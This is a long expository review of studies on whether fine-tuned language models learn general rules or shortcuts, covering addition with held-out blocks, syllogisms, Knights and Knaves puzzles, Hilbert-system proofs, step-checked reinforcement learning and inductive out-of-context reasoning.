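Among six-step problems, the error rate of the model trained on rule-priority problems rose from 4.5% to 42.7% on label-priority problems, where a coin toss would get 50%. The inequality above shows how this can happen even when no region of inputs is removed. Some of the six-step problems must have been at least nine times as likely under the label-priority method as under the rule-priority method.

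Careless execution cannot explain the 57.3%, because BERT got 99.0% of the same problems right after training on problems of that kind. BERT had learned the wrong rule in training, even though it could represent the right one. Zhang and colleagues showed that it could by setting the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

Part of that rule was to count the if-then rules in a problem. Adding an if-then rule can only increase what is provable, so problems with many rules more often have the answer "yes". In the rule-priority set, the answer was "yes" for 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. When the researchers rebuilt the set so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules, accuracy on six-step label-priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Other features still predicted the answer, and balancing just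 three of them would have required generating at least 56 times as much data. Training on a mixture of both kinds of problem did not fix this either, as accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered the label-priority method.

### Removing the neighbours

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and on four other maths tasks. When they trained it on a random 70% of the examples, it got all the others right. They then trained it on everything except a square block of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. GPT-2 could do sums near the edge of the block but failed in the middle. It did not fail this way when the block was only 10 wide, but it did with larger blocks, wherever the researchers put them. They concluded that GPT-2 relied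 on similar training cases and had not learned the rule.

Training GPT-2 to write out its working digit by digit changed which of the held-out sums it got wrong. It could now do 42+43 but not 47+48, because the tens column of 47+48 needs the step 4+4+1, which occurred nowhere in training. Hu and colleagues count this as reliance on cases too, but the model may have learned column addition with a table of digit sums that was missing an entry. By their definition, a model reasons by rule if it needs only a finite set of such steps and a reasonable training set can cover them. Here, holding out a block of sums had removed one of the steps from training.

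Larger models did better, but pretraining seems to have mattered more than size. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, learned base-9 addition from scratch. It got 92% of sums right when the test sums were chosen at random, and 30.2% when they came from a block removed from the training data. Its mistakes followed a pattern. In another run with larger numbers, it answered 501, 502 and 503 to 400+401, 400+402 and 400+403, instead of 801, 802 and 803.

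The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B showed no hole after fine-tuning on the same task. When Hu and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I in both training and testing, the hole came back, although the model still got nearly all the training sums right. Pretraining had apparently given it something useful about numbers in their usual notation, not a general ability to find a rule from examples. Even with ordinary digits, it got 91.9% of four-digit sums right but only 51.5% of six-digit ones.

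GPT-3.5 fits this account less well. Hu and colleagues removed a block 300 wide from the training data for base-9 sums of numbers below 700, and GPT-3.5 still got 97.5% of the block right, compared with 99.98% after a random split. For a sum in the middle of the block, every training example differed by at least about 150 in one or both numbers. Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models can make use of more distant cases. But if cases at any distance can count as close enough, no result could show that a model isn't relying on them. The 97.5% score looks more like the model learned a rule that it sometimes fails to apply.

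Variety in the training data also affects whether a model learns a rule. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. After an example of the form ABB, the model sees two new tokens and should repeat the second; after ABA, it should repeat the first. In some training sets, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a model could infer the role from the token alone. All models trained on these sets scored almost perfectly on unseen inputs that kept the same roles. When the researchers reversed the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies did well.

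Li and Webb also replaced the models' internal representation of one role with that of the other. If a model uses the rule, this should switch its answer to the one the opposite pattern would give. The answer switched only 5% of the time when training used 100 tokens and two rules, but 95% of the time when it used the same tokens and ten rules.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a transformer can predict the output for a missing input without relying on similar examples. In the task, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray withheld the correct output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Changing any single cell reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite output. Gray proves that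 nearest-neighbour prediction and several related methods must fail on the missing pattern.

A two-layer transformer sometimes found the missing output. It had to predict four steps ahead, so a wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused errors in later cells, which training corrected. The model found the output in only 8 of 80 short training runs, but in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns it had missed at first. On a rule with wider neighbourhoods, it succeeded in all ten runs, but in none when it predicted only one step ahead.

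Only direct evidence of the hidden output was therefore missing, and Gray shows that two steps of the row's history determine that output uniquely. In the experiment of Hu and colleagues, the training sums give no evidence, even indirect, about the removed block. Its answers can be inferred only by expecting addition to work the same way everywhere.

### Longer inputs and slips

A model may also fail on longer inputs because, even with the right rule, it has more chances to make mistakes in applying it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, accuracy over n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, accuracy is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Such mistakes therefore cause a gradual decline that starts within the training range, whereas a rule that works only for short inputs causes a sudden drop beyond that range.

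*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a test of consumer models on adding two numbers of 1 to 100 digits each, with a prompt that asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Most errors fell into a few explainable types. Outsiders cannot say which of these lengths were out-of-distribution, because they do not know P for a commercial model.

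A model may also have more than one procedure for the same rule. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a formula that predicts accuracy on addition from the length of the numbers fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the researchers made all three models split the numbers into digits and add them by a fixed method, the formula fitted all three. They suspect that Gemini Pro had been choosing different algorithms for different lengths. If so, its accuracy on plain addition reflected both slips and changes of method, and a single accuracy figure could not separate the two.

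*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a nearly correct procedure for addition. A language model usually writes a sum from its first digit onwards, before it has worked out the carries, and the paper gives evidence that models look only one column ahead. This gives the correct first digit for 147+291, where the hundreds add to 3 and the tens to 13, making the first digit 4. For 147+245+312+104, the hundreds add to 7 and the tens to 9, so looking one column ahead gives a first digit of 7. But the units add to 18, which raises the tens to 10, and the correct sum is 808.

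With two numbers, this method leaves the digit uncertain only when the next column adds to 9, which happens for one pair of random digits in ten. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as high as 3, so the digit is uncertain whenever the next column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens three times in ten. Whether going from two numbers to four makes the input longer or changes the rule depends on whether the original rule is "add everything up" or "add two numbers". Either way, the model's method was a shortcut that happened to suit sums of two numbers.

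Mistakes in applying a rule are easiest to see when the model writes down each step. Hu and colleagues put a program for column addition in the prompt and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on only 100 sums of up to five digits to recite and carry out each line. It then got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. Their error analysis found that models trained this way always chose the right line to carry out next but sometimes got a basic operation wrong. For example, when removing the last item from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, a model occasionally wrote 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, losing the 3 as well.

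Models can also generalise to deeper problems without such help. The transformers in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) learned to follow a chain of 12 items through reinforcement learning that scored only the final answer. The training problems needed at most four steps, but the trained models also solved problems that needed up to eleven.

### When the rule gives no answer

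In all these tests, the rule determines a correct answer for the new input. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) studied inputs that have no correct answer. They tested for rule extrapolation, which means continuing to follow one rule after the prompt has broken another. They trained several kinds of network on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which obey two rules: the a's come first, and there are as many a's as b's. The prompt bbaab already breaks the first rule, so no completion can obey both, but a model can still obey the second by adding one more a.

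Transformers did this 66% of the time, compared with 15% for random output and 30% to 44% for three other advanced types of network. When the rule required equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, the transformers' score fell to 19%, though chance was only 0.3%. All four types had followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts. When the rule required an even number of a's, transformers did worse than chance on ordinary prompts too, while the LSTM, an older type of network, extrapolated the rule 86% of the time. The researchers report the highest accuracy each model reached, so these figures are probably generous.

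The training strings never show which rule should still apply when the other is broken, so a model that ignores the equal-numbers rule after bbaab is not wrong in the way that a model that miscalculates 4,812+977 is. The researchers had to choose, and they defend their choice by appeal to simplicity. Their ideal learner weights each explanation of the training data by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it, so simple explanations dominate its predictions. Their transformer also learned to put a's before b's earlier than it learned to match their numbers, which they see as evidence that it too prefers simpler rules.

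### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity can also lead a learner away from the right rule. Yang and colleagues study an idealised learner that chooses the predictor with the shortest description length among those that agree with f on every training input. A predictor's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down. At most 2ᵏ predictors can have a length of k bits or less, so short predictors are scarce. Real training does not literally choose the shortest predictor, but it does seem to favour simple solutions.

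This works well for unseen inputs from P. Because short predictors are scarce, one that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. With n examples, the learner's error on P is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where |f| is the length of the true rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%.

But the bound can hold even if the learner has not found f. If a shorter predictor, known as a shortcut, also fits the training data, the learner chooses that one, and its error on P is still low. Suppose the rule accepts strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s, and the training set contains every string of up to four digits. The rule accepts only two of these, 01 and 0011. A list of those two strings can be shorter than a procedure that compares the numbers of 0s and 1s, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

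Chain of thought gives the learner more possible shortcuts. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, a model works out 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. A predictor that sees the whole chain can use an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in training, or the position in the text where certain answers tend to appear. The true rule is still available, and it is at most a constant factor longer than it would be if the predictor saw only the current sub-problem, but the learner takes a shortcut whenever the shortcut is shorter than the rule.

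A recursive model solves each sub-problem in a separate context and passes back only the answer. If Π(x) is the part of the full text x in the model's current context, its prediction has the form g(Π(x)), so two texts with the same Π(x) get the same prediction. A predictor that copies a value from outside the sub-problem cannot be written in this form, so the learner cannot choose it, however short it is. Once the model solves a sub-problem correctly in training, it will solve it correctly inside any larger problem.

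Yang and colleagues also prove that if a rule over the whole text fits the training data and is shorter than any rule over the visible part that does so, its answer to some familiar sub-problem must change with the surrounding text. Otherwise, it would give the same answers given only the visible part. It would then be a rule over the visible part that fits the training data and is shorter than the shortest such rule, which is a contradiction.

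They tested this with six-layer transformers that evaluated such expressions. All training texts were at most 595 tokens long. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers by length, as a multiple of that limit.

| Length of text | Recursive model | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
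| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Slips cannot explain why ordinary chain of thought fails beyond the training range. If they were the only cause, an error rate of 0.4% near the top of that range would rise to only about 1% at nearly twice the maximum, but the actual rate was 86%. The answers are single digits, so guessing would score about 10%.

To see what the models had learned instead, the researchers planted six shortcuts, such as an intermediate value the model could copy. Each gave a signal that matched the answer throughout training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought models were at least 99.7% accurate when the signal matched the answer and at most 14.7% accurate when it didn't. Between 70% and 99% of their test answers followed the signal, so they were applying the wrong rule quite accurately. The recursive models, which had no access to the signals, were between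 86% and 99.7% accurate.

Isolating a sub-problem removes only the shortcuts that depend on text outside it. It would not stop a model from memorising 01 and 0011, because that shortcut uses only the text of the sub-problem. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers on sub-problems that never appeared in training, which is why the recursive models did worse on the longest texts, where some sub-problems were longer than any they had trained on. The researchers also supplied the division into sub-problems through the training data, and a model without such data would have to find that division itself.

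## Fine-tuning on deduction: does the skill carry over?

The rules of logic are the same whatever the subject. If p implies q and p is true, then q is true, so a model that has learned this rule from worked examples should be able to apply it to new sentences. Deduction tasks also suit researchers because a program can generate as many problems as they want and check every answer. The model doesn't have to discover a hidden rule, as it does in the made-up arithmetics, but it does have to choose among several known rules at each step of a proof, and some of the failures below come from choosing badly.

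In 2023 Morishita and colleagues published Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), a corpus of artificial proofs. A program builds each proof from a few basic rules, from which all the others can be derived, and translates it into English. Their results suggested that training on such proofs also improves more general reasoning. But in the 2022 BERT experiment, high scores on generated problems came partly from counting if-then rules, so a test of deduction needs problems that differ from the training set in some controlled way.

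### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Ann says "Bob is a knave", and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be a lie, which is impossible for a knight. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who told the truth, is a knight.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated puzzles like this with two to eight people for *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on one puzzle size at a time, using 1,000 training puzzles (200 for two-person puzzles, because few different ones exist). An answer counted as correct only if it got every person right. The puzzles were hard for models of that time. Apart from OpenAI's o1, none of the 17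 models they tested without fine-tuning solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person ones.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all its training puzzles. To find out how much of this was memory, the researchers changed each puzzle slightly so that its answer changed too. If Bob says "Exactly one of us is a knight" instead, Bob becomes the knight and Ann the knave. Anyone who can work out the original puzzle can work out this one, but a remembered answer is now wrong. The memorisation score is

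memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. A model that solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

The score was about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, so for roughly half of them the models could solve only the version they had practised. But a model that has memorised nothing can also score above zero just by making mistakes on some puzzles. For example, a model that solves a random 70% of all puzzles, seen or unseen, scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The stronger evidence for memorisation is that the scores were higher on training puzzles than on test ones.

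Rewording a puzzle lowered accuracy less than changing its logic, with one exception. When the prompt stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the models had been given the definitions they needed. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definitions because knights are usually the honest characters.

The models had also learned something general. Training on puzzles of one size improved accuracy on almost every other size. The larger puzzles also tested the models on longer inputs. The gains were biggest on puzzles with up to six people. GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles solved about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so no model could have solved many unseen ones by recalling stored answers.

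Memorisation and transfer grew together during training. This is possible because the memorisation score also rises with accuracy. Suppose a model solves 40% of its training puzzles, nine in ten of them only in their original form, and later solves 95%, six in ten of them only in their original form. Its score rises from 0.36 to 0.57, although it is now less likely to fail when a puzzle it has solved is changed. Llama3-8B followed this pattern.

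### Bare answers and worked steps

Xie and colleagues trained some models on complete solutions written by a program, and others on only the puzzles and their final answers. The models trained without solutions still learned a good deal. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training, but solved 52% of new ones after training on 10,000 puzzles with only their final answers.

Worked steps generally helped GPT-4o-mini more, especially with 10,000 puzzles. Llama3-8B struggled to learn from them with 1,000 puzzles or fewer, perhaps because the model was too small. GPT-4o-mini learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy when one step in each solution was wrong, and did worse still when the researchers shuffled the steps. Even so, it improved on new puzzles when every training solution contained one of these faults, presumably because the final answers were still right.

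In another test, Llama3-8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer had at least one person's role reversed. The researchers suggest that it learned from the roles that were still right. But if every number of reversals, from one to all the roles, was equally likely, a five-person answer had three wrong roles on average, so some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when at most half were.

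The researchers also looked for traces of a method inside Llama3-8B by recording its internal activity on 200 true and 200 false statements about a puzzle and training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. In the middle layers the classifier was almost perfect. Its accuracy was inflated because it was fitted and scored on the same 400 statements, but it did much worse on the model before fine-tuning. Training on bare answers therefore probably gave the model some internal record of whether a statement was true.

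### Deeper proofs

In Knights and Knaves a program checks only the final answer. In formal logic it can check every line. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained models to write proofs in a Hilbert system, which has two axioms and one rule of inference:

A → (B → A)

(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

from A → B and A, infer B.

Any formula can stand in for A, B and C. The system is small but awkward to use. Deriving "p implies r" from "p implies q" and "q implies r" takes seven lines, and the first is (q → r) → (p → (q → r)), which few people would think to write.

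A program generates the proofs backwards. It starts from a random goal h, picks a random formula f, makes f and f → h the new goals, and repeats until it reaches the required depth. The goals it leaves unproved become the assumptions. A random formula is seldom an instance of an axiom, so most of these proofs probably apply the inference rule many times and need less ingenuity than the seven-line example.

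They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 1 billion weights, on 9,000 proofs of depths 7, 10 and 13. For some of the fine-tuned models, they also varied the training proofs by replacing each variable with a random formula. Replacing p with (y₁ → y₂) throughout a valid proof, for example, gives another valid proof with the same structure. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs at the depths used in training.

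| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, varied proofs | 98 | 66 | 32 |
| 8B, plain proofs | 78 | 40 | 28 |
| 1B, varied proofs | 54 | 30 | 4 |
| 1B, plain proofs | 52 | 30 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 67 | 48 | 26 |

Each fine-tuned figure comes from about 50 proofs, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to a single proof. The gain from varied proofs at depth 7 is real, at least for the larger model, but the gain at depth 13 could be due to chance. Before fine-tuning, neither Llama model could write a valid proof from examples in the prompt.

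These proofs were unseen but of familiar depths, and the best model still failed two times in three at depth 13. If the error rate per level were constant, 98% accuracy at depth 7 would imply about 96% at depth 13. Proofs can branch, so the number of lines may grow faster than the depth, and a model also has more formulas to choose from at each step. Xia and colleagues point out that deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises in this logic is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case and any reasoner should get worse with depth.

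They also tested proof depths from 4 to 28. Accuracy fell with depth, and the small model's fell more sharply after depth 10. But we can't learn much about transfer beyond the training range from a model that fails most of the time at the edge of it.

Training on varied proofs helped most on another test, which kept the depth at 7 but used more deeply nested formulas. With this training, the 1B model did about as well as the 8B model on the more complex formulas. The random substitutions had already put nested formulas into the training set, so these inputs were out-of-distribution only for the models trained on plain proofs. However, accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers altered more than 70% of the proofs.

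### When shorter problems are harder

Some models have more trouble with problems simpler than those in training than with deeper ones. Two studies with several researchers in common found this with syllogisms, arguments built from "all", "no", "some" and "some are not". In both, the model reads a list of statements about invented words and a conclusion, and has to pick out the smallest set of statements that proves the conclusion. There are seven types of inference, and the length of an inference is the number of "all" statements among its premises, so "all a are b, all b are c, therefore all a are c" has length 2.

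Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, fine-tuned three small Qwen 2.5 models in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training problem contains the statements, a conclusion and the correct selection. In meta-learning, each problem also contains three solved examples of the same type of inference, so the model practises using examples in a prompt. It trains only on the answer to the final question. Both methods used the same set of solved problems, and the ordinary models trained for more passes to make up for the extra examples.

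The researchers trained on 1,000 problems for each combination of type and length. They then repeated the training without either the five longest or the five shortest lengths of each type, and tested on the omitted lengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training | Familiar lengths, new statements | Longer than in training | Shorter than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Ordinary | 85.6 | 63.5 | 56.7 |
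| 1.5B | Meta-learning | 93.1 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| 3B | Ordinary | 93.0 | 76.8 | 71.9 |
| 3B | Meta-learning | 96.2 | 87.6 | 77.2 |
| 7B | Ordinary | 95.8 | 80.8 | 71.1 |
| 7B | Meta-learning | 98.1 | 90.0 | 76.2 |

Every model did worse on shorter problems than on longer ones. Meta-learning helped throughout, though its advantage on familiar lengths shrank as the models grew. Part of the advantage comes from the prompt, where three solved examples of the right type show the model which inference to look for. The ordinary models were also tested with these examples, and their reported score is the better of the two results, but they had never practised using them. Two models from outside the experiment were given the same examples. GPT-4o scored 39.8%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 88.5%.

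In the last two columns, the solved examples had the lengths used in training. When they had the unfamiliar lengths instead, the 7B model's score rose from 90.0% to 96.8% on longer problems and from 76.2% to 83.4% on shorter ones. The smallest model gained 15 points on longer problems and almost nothing on shorter ones.

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, got a similar result with other models, Google's FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini. They generated about 1.1 million training problems from 30 sets of statements, trained FLAN-T5 on 80% of them and GPT-4o-mini on 25%, and tested both on new sets. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model on all lengths. On the longest problems, FLAN-T5 scored 80% without having seen those lengths in training and 79% with them, and GPT-4o-mini scored 82% and 83%. Long problems were hard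 for both models, but training on them made almost no difference. On the shortest problems, training on those lengths helped much more, raising FLAN-T5 from 84% to 99% and GPT-4o-mini from 76% to 98%.

This would be strange if the models had learned the rules, since every long chain of "all" statements contains shorter ones. On shorter problems, 28% to 43% of the Qwen 7B models' wrong answers contained the right statements plus unnecessary ones. On longer problems, 82% to 90% of their wrong answers left out a necessary "all" statement. When Vargas Guzmán and colleagues counted answers with unnecessary statements as correct, since they still prove the conclusion, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 26 points on the shortest problems of each type. The models seem to have learned how long an answer usually is, as well as how to find it. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini trained on worked solutions to 10,000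 eight-person puzzles sometimes got stuck on two-person ones, listing assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion.

Padding doesn't explain everything, because results varied so much between types of inference. On one complicated type, GPT-4o-mini scored 93% on both familiar lengths and unseen short ones. On another, it fell from 91% to 20%. An example of that second type is "all ducks are birds, all geese are white, some ducks are not white, therefore some birds are not geese". Three of the seven types lead to a conclusion of the form "some b are not c". The models had evidently learned all three patterns, but they sometimes chose the wrong one and made up a statement to complete it.

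### From symbols to ordinary language

All these tests stay within one kind of logic problem. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on symbolic problems helps with questions in ordinary prose. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on one kind of symbolic problem at a time. For deduction, the model had to find truth values that satisfy a set of formulas. For induction, it had to continue a number sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30. For abduction, or inferring an explanation, it had to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. They also trained a set of models on all three.

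The test tasks were solving detective puzzles, explaining everyday events, justifying a reading of an ambiguous pronoun, solving logic problems in English, and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Most of these fall outside the five kinds of new input because the trained rule does not determine the right answer. Solving a detective puzzle, for example, takes knowledge of people as well as logic.

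The paper reports gains of up to 14.60 points, the largest being Llama's rise from 48.60% to 63.20% on the pronoun task after training on abduction. Averaged over the five tasks, the best fine-tuned Llama scored 59.2%, up from 55.4% before training, and the best fine-tuned Qwen scored 71.0%, up from 68.4%. The researchers trained 64 versions, one for each combination of two models, two sources of worked solutions, four training sets and four fine-tuning methods. In the full results, 30 of the 64 had a higher average than the same model before training.

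Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction generally transfers best, and it did produce the best version of Qwen. However, only 6 of the 16 deduction-trained versions improved on the untrained model, fewer than for any other training set. One version of Llama rose from 14% to 70% on new symbolic deduction problems, while its average on the five prose tasks fell from 55.4% to 52.0%. It gained a few points on logic problems in English and claim checking but lost more on the other three tasks, especially explaining everyday events (74.0% to 57.3%).

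The quality of the worked solutions may matter, though not in an obvious way. Two larger models wrote them, and the researchers discarded only very short ones and did not check the logic. Llama-3.3-70B solved just 33% of the deduction problems, compared with 82% for Qwen3-30B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B did better on the prose tasks after deduction training with the weaker teacher's solutions (58.7% at best, against 54.8%). The researchers guess that models learn more easily from a teacher of their own family because its style is closer to theirs. If so, part of what carries over from such training is writing style rather than logic.

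Some individual answers do look like a gain in deduction. One logic problem contains the false premise that Antarctica lies on the South Shetland Islands. Before deduction training, the Qwen model replaced this premise with the correct geography and got the wrong answer. After training, one version flagged the premise as possibly false, reasoned from it anyway, and answered correctly.

### Rewarding valid steps

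A model that copies worked solutions can pick up faulty steps as readily as sound ones. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with a check on each step. In its method, Proof-R1, the model writes a proof in which every step lists the statements it relies on, its conclusion and the rule it uses. A logic solver checks whether the listed statements contradict the negation of the conclusion. If they do, the conclusion follows, and later steps may rely on it. A separate check tests whether the step uses the rule it names. When the final answer is right, only the steps it depends on share the credit.

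ProverQA is a set of logic problems whose premises appear in both English and formal notation. Reinforcement learning on this set raised accuracy on new ProverQA problems from 46.3% to 54.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.8% to 89.3% for GLM-Z1-9B, an open Chinese reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning on checked proofs gave 44.7% and 74.4%. The comparison isn't matched in the way Hou and colleagues asked for, since reinforcement learning used about 70,000 fresh attempts and supervised fine-tuning used a fixed set of proofs.

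FOLIO, a set of English logic problems written by people, gives stronger evidence of transfer. Some of its proofs need rules for "all" and "some" from seven families absent from the training problems. One such rule goes from "some people are poets" and "all poets are dreamers" to "some people are dreamers". Logical consequence is the same as in training, so this resembles testing on a region of inputs removed from the training data. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's steps were valid, and how often they also followed the rule the model named.

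| Steps in FOLIO proofs | Valid, before | Valid, after | Follows named rule, before | Follows named rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 64.7% | 81.6% | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Rules absent from training | 63.2% | 86.2% | 34.9% | 63.1% |

The improvement was at least as large on the unfamiliar rules. But the model had surely met such inferences in pretraining, since nearly two thirds of its steps of this kind were valid before the new training. Proof-R1 probably made the model apply these rules more reliably. The test also covered only 51 problems, with three attempts at each, and the trained and untrained models wrote different steps, so their percentages come from different proofs.

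Fine-tuning did not always improve answers and reasoning steps together. On FOLIO, Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose only from 136 to 139 out of 153. Before fine-tuning, it already got most answers right, even though more than a third of its steps were invalid. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B's answer accuracy rose much more, from 49.7% to 62.8%, but its share of valid steps hardly changed (69.0% to 69.3%). On ProofWriter, another set of logic problems, Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, with correct answers rising from 80.9% to 94.9% and valid steps from 77.1% to 97.6%.

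### Mastering the training set without transfer

Reinforcement learning can also produce a model that does well on only one set of questions. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, someone moves the marble to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The rule, at least in stories like this one, is simply that people believe what they last saw or heard.

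The researchers trained small models on combinations of published question sets, rewarding correct answers, and tested them on sets left out of training. Scores rose on the kinds of questions used in training but not on the others. With longer training, scores on the familiar kinds rose further, while scores on the rest stayed flat or fell. The researchers concluded that the models had exploited statistical patterns in the training questions, much as BERT had in 2022.

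Rewarding only the answer cannot be the whole explanation, since training on bare answers produced considerable transfer in Knights and Knaves. Part of the explanation may be how much information an answer contains. The solution to an eight-person puzzle is one of 256 possible combinations, and the puzzles are random, so few shortcuts will fit a thousand of them. A question about where Sally will look has only two or three plausible answers, and the stories in a question set tend to follow a few plots. Model size could also explain the gap between the two results, because GPT-4o-mini did better than Llama3-8B on the puzzles, and the theory-of-mind experiments did not include large models.

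## Fine-tuning when the rule is hidden in the examples

A model fine-tuned on logic problems has usually seen the rules in pretraining, and its training proofs often state them explicitly. Learning a rule is harder when no training text states it. For example, one text might show that a function f turns 19 into 6 and another that it turns −30 into −10, but no text would state that f divides by 3 and rounds down. The model has to store the rule in its weights, because the test prompt contains no examples to infer it from.

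Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out of context" because the evidence appeared only in training, and "inductive" because no single text determines the rule (subtracting 13 also turns 19 into 6). They define a task by a hidden value z, a process that turns z into training texts, and another that turns z into test questions. For f, the training texts are input-output pairs, and the test questions ask for a definition of f or for the input that gives a particular output. A model that only stored the pairs could not write the definition. Their motivation was a safety concern that a developer might delete a dangerous fact from the training data and a model might still reconstruct it from hints in the remaining texts.

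### Five hidden rules

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them. The table shows a training example from each task and what GPT-3.5 could do afterwards without writing a chain of thought.

| Task | A training example | What it hides | GPT-3.5 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | Named the right city 56% of the time |
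| Functions | f(19) = 6 | f divides by 3 and rounds down | Defined most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | 76 → 75, 45 → 44, −19 → −20 | Every text uses either x − 1 or 3x | Above the baseline, but poor |
| Coins | The coin KLS landed heads | KLS lands heads 70% of the time | Often right about which side a coin favours, weak on the exact figure |
| Parity | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | Gave the right values 80% probability on average |

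The locations task replaced the names of five large cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with code numbers. Each training text gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. A single distance leaves a circle of possible locations, so the model has to combine several. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so that a close neighbour couldn't reveal the answer. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them to figures it remembered from pretraining.

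A model might say "Paris" simply because Paris is famous, so the researchers also measured how often the models gave the same answer for the other codes. The models named a city more often for its own code than for the others. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common food of the coded city from five options, including dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

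Every prompt, in training and in testing, stated that a company had given each of the world's cities a code, so the models did not have to infer that the code stood for a real city. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 similar help when they told it that the unknown rule was a number base.

GPT-3.5 was off by 283 km on average when estimating distances to new cities more than 2,000 km away. It did worse on closer cities, probably because its training answers contained almost no distances that short. A model could therefore identify Paris and still misjudge how far it is from a nearby town. The difficulty in this case was applying the rule to unfamiliar inputs rather than inferring it.

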